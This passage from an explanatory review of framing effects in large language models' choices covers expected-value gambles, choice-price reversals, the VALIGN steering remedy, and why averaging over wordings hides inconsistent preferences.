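*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* used many more gambles and also found that newer models mostly follow expected value. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 3% of the time when it had the lower one. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 83% and 54%. When the expected values were equal, the six newer models usually chose the sure option, taking the gamble between 14% and 38% of the time.

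The disease problem is a tie of this kind, so a model can do the arithmetic perfectly and still choose based on the wording. Good arithmetic is therefore not evidence that a model satisfies description invariance. Following the four rules of rational choice that Tak and colleagues tested, such as transitivity, is not evidence of it either. Reasoning made models follow these rules more closely, but none of the rules is about different descriptions of the same option, so a model could obey all four within each frame and still reverse its choice between frames.

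Tied prices may also help explain why reasoning did not remove the gamble-pricing reversals. In *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, choices and prices still disagreed 30.7% of the time at the highest reasoning settings. Suppose a model prices two bets at their shared expected value and always chooses the safer one. Its answers are consistent, because equal prices are compatible with either choice. But a tie counts as half a win for each bet, so this pair gets an inconsistency rate of 50%, all of it in the classic direction.

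If half of the pairs behaved this way and the rest were consistent, the average would be 25%, close to the 25.4% observed in that direction. This is only a possible explanation, and counting ties separately would test it. If it is right, reasoning models' persistent reversals conflict much less with their near-perfect arithmetic than they seem to.

### Steering a model away from the frame

Hwang and colleagues also developed VALIGN, a remedy that adds an instruction to rely on core values and changes the model's internal state while it processes the prompt. VALIGN does not require retraining the model.

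The first step is to ask the model which values guide its decisions and record its internal state as a direction, w. The second is to compare the states produced by framed and original prompts, which gives four directions, v₁ to v₄, along which temporal and vivid wording move the state most. When the model reads a new prompt, VALIGN replaces its state h with

h′ = (h + αw) − Σ [(h + αw) · vᵢ] vᵢ.

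The first bracket moves the state towards the model's stated values, with strength α. The sum then removes the part of the result along the four framing directions.

VALIGN reduced the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral. Without the removal step, Llama's flip rate under temporal framing was 45.6%, higher than the 30.2% with no treatment. This gives the word-association account some causal support, since removing the directions linked to temporal wording affected the flip rate.

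However, Llama's flip rate of 13.2% is also below the 18% to 23% that neutral paraphrases had produced, so VALIGN may make the model less responsive to any change in wording. That is an improvement only if the model still changes its decision when the facts change, which a flip rate between versions with the same facts cannot measure.

A simple instruction to judge objectively did far worse, raising the flip rates to between 50% and 53%. Answers chosen by coin toss would flip half the time, so the instruction may have made these small models erratic without making them more sensitive to framing.

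### What each remedy repairs

| Remedy | What it can repair | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Errors in comparing expected values | Ties, and cues the model treats as instructions |
| Stating both halves of an outcome | Ambiguity such as "at least 200" | Sensitivity to emphasis and order |
| Instructions to be rational | An unclear goal | Most of the bias, in the models tested |
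| Averaging over balanced frames | Estimates that depend on one frame | A different answer in each frame |
| Steering internal states | Shifts along directions already measured | Shifts from other kinds of wording |
| Retraining | A general attitude to risk | Frame effects, unless training targets them |

Allowing longer reasoning can help only if the model uses it. When Won and colleagues raised Claude Opus 5's effort setting from lowest to highest, the share of answers with visible reasoning rose only from 0% to 21.8%, and the model's tendency to pick a fixed position did not change. Claude Opus 5 is the newest model in these experiments on causes and remedies, so they do not cover models released in autumn 2026. The comparison of reasoning and conversational models extends only to GPT-5.1, and the work on internal states uses small models from 2024.

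Restating both halves works best when software rewrites the question, as in the probability canonicalization that Zhang and colleagues tested. However, this fixes the input without changing the model.

Retraining could in principle change the model itself. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) changed a model's attitude to risk using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The new attitude carried over to questions unlike those in training. But changing a model's general attitude to risk does not by itself remove a frame effect. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) discusses using tests of rational choice as a training signal. To reduce frame effects, such a signal would have to include different descriptions of the same decision and penalise the model for answering them differently.

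### Why averaging does not create a stable preference

Suppose a model picks the safe option in 90% of runs under gain wording and 20% under loss wording. A study that uses each wording half the time records an average of 55%. If it does this for every topic, the wording doesn't skew comparisons between topics. But a user who uses the loss wording still gets the safe option only 20% of the time.

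The 55% also depends on how the researcher weights the wordings. With two loss wordings for every gain wording, the average would be 43%, and the gamble would become the more common choice. The model would be the same in both cases, so neither average can be its underlying preference.

Averages can hide the same problem when questions have right answers. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and instructions for robots, found that models with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency across framings. For example, a model could answer half the questions correctly in each of two framings without answering any question correctly in both. *DeFrame* (2026) similarly found that the amount of social bias a test detects in a model can differ substantially between framings.

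Software can still benefit from balanced frames by asking the model each question in both wordings. If the answers agree, the user's choice of words made no difference. If they disagree, the software can report the disagreement or ask the user for more information, which it couldn't do if it only averaged the answers.
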